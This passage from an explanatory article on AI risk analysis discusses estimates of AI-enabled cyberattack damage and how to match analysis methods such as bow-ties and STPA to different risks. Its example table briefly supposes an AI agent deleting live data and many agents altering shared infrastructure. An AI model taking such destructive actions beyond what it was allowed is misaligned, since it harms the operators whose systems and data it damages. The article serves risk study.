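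In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated damage, though no single factor was the main cause in all seven. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues suspect that the apparent reduction is partly an error. The original ranges had long upper tails, which raise the average, and the language models often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. The language models also predicted less total risk than the human experts in the one scenario that both assessed.

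Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the comparisons may help set priorities. Even the comparisons need care, because the way the language models filled in ranges may have reversed the direction of two results. The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond. More successful attacks might attract more criminals or lead companies to spend more on security, so even this subject involves feedback that a fixed causal chain leaves out.

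The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably by how long human experts need for them. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the trend. Analysts can make a new estimate when a model's test scores rise, but once the model solves every problem in the test, the estimate stays the same however much the model improves.

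### Matching the method to the risk

Causal chains suit cyberattacks because specialists already know the usual steps and have records of past attacks. Other risks lack these advantages. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that diagrams tracing an event back to its causes are poorly suited to competition between AI companies, where each company's actions change what the others do. It adds that discrimination is hard to quantify.

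Perrow's two dimensions, the complexity of interactions and the tightness of coupling, offer a rough way to choose.

| | People have time to intervene | Events move too fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The steps are known** | A bow-tie, with numbers where records exist. Example: ransomware | A bow-tie with automatic barriers, and a fault tree to find shared causes. Example: an agent deleting live data |
| **Parts interact in unexpected ways** | STPA or FRAM, followed by regular measurements. Example: safeguards drifting at an AI company | STPA before deployment, and changes that slow or separate the parts. Example: many agents altering the same infrastructure |

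GPT-4o belongs in the lower left because its training changes interacted unexpectedly, but OpenAI had time to restore the old version. Slow drift in an organisation also belongs there, and is hard to analyse with a bow-tie because it has no obvious top event. Perrow would also ask whether anyone should run a system in the lower right at all.

A risk can move between these boxes. If AI agents carry out a ransomware attack in minutes, the steps may be the same as before, but a security team that used to have days to respond will need automatic barriers.

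Choosing the row is harder, because people tend to notice unexpected interactions only after an accident. Shell would have put the unit at Moerdijk in the top row, since everyone there believed that the liquid could not react with the pellets. A company that is unsure could begin with a short STPA, because a team that starts with a bow-tie may never put the dangerous interaction on the diagram. If the interactions turn out to be simple, the company will have lost a few weeks.
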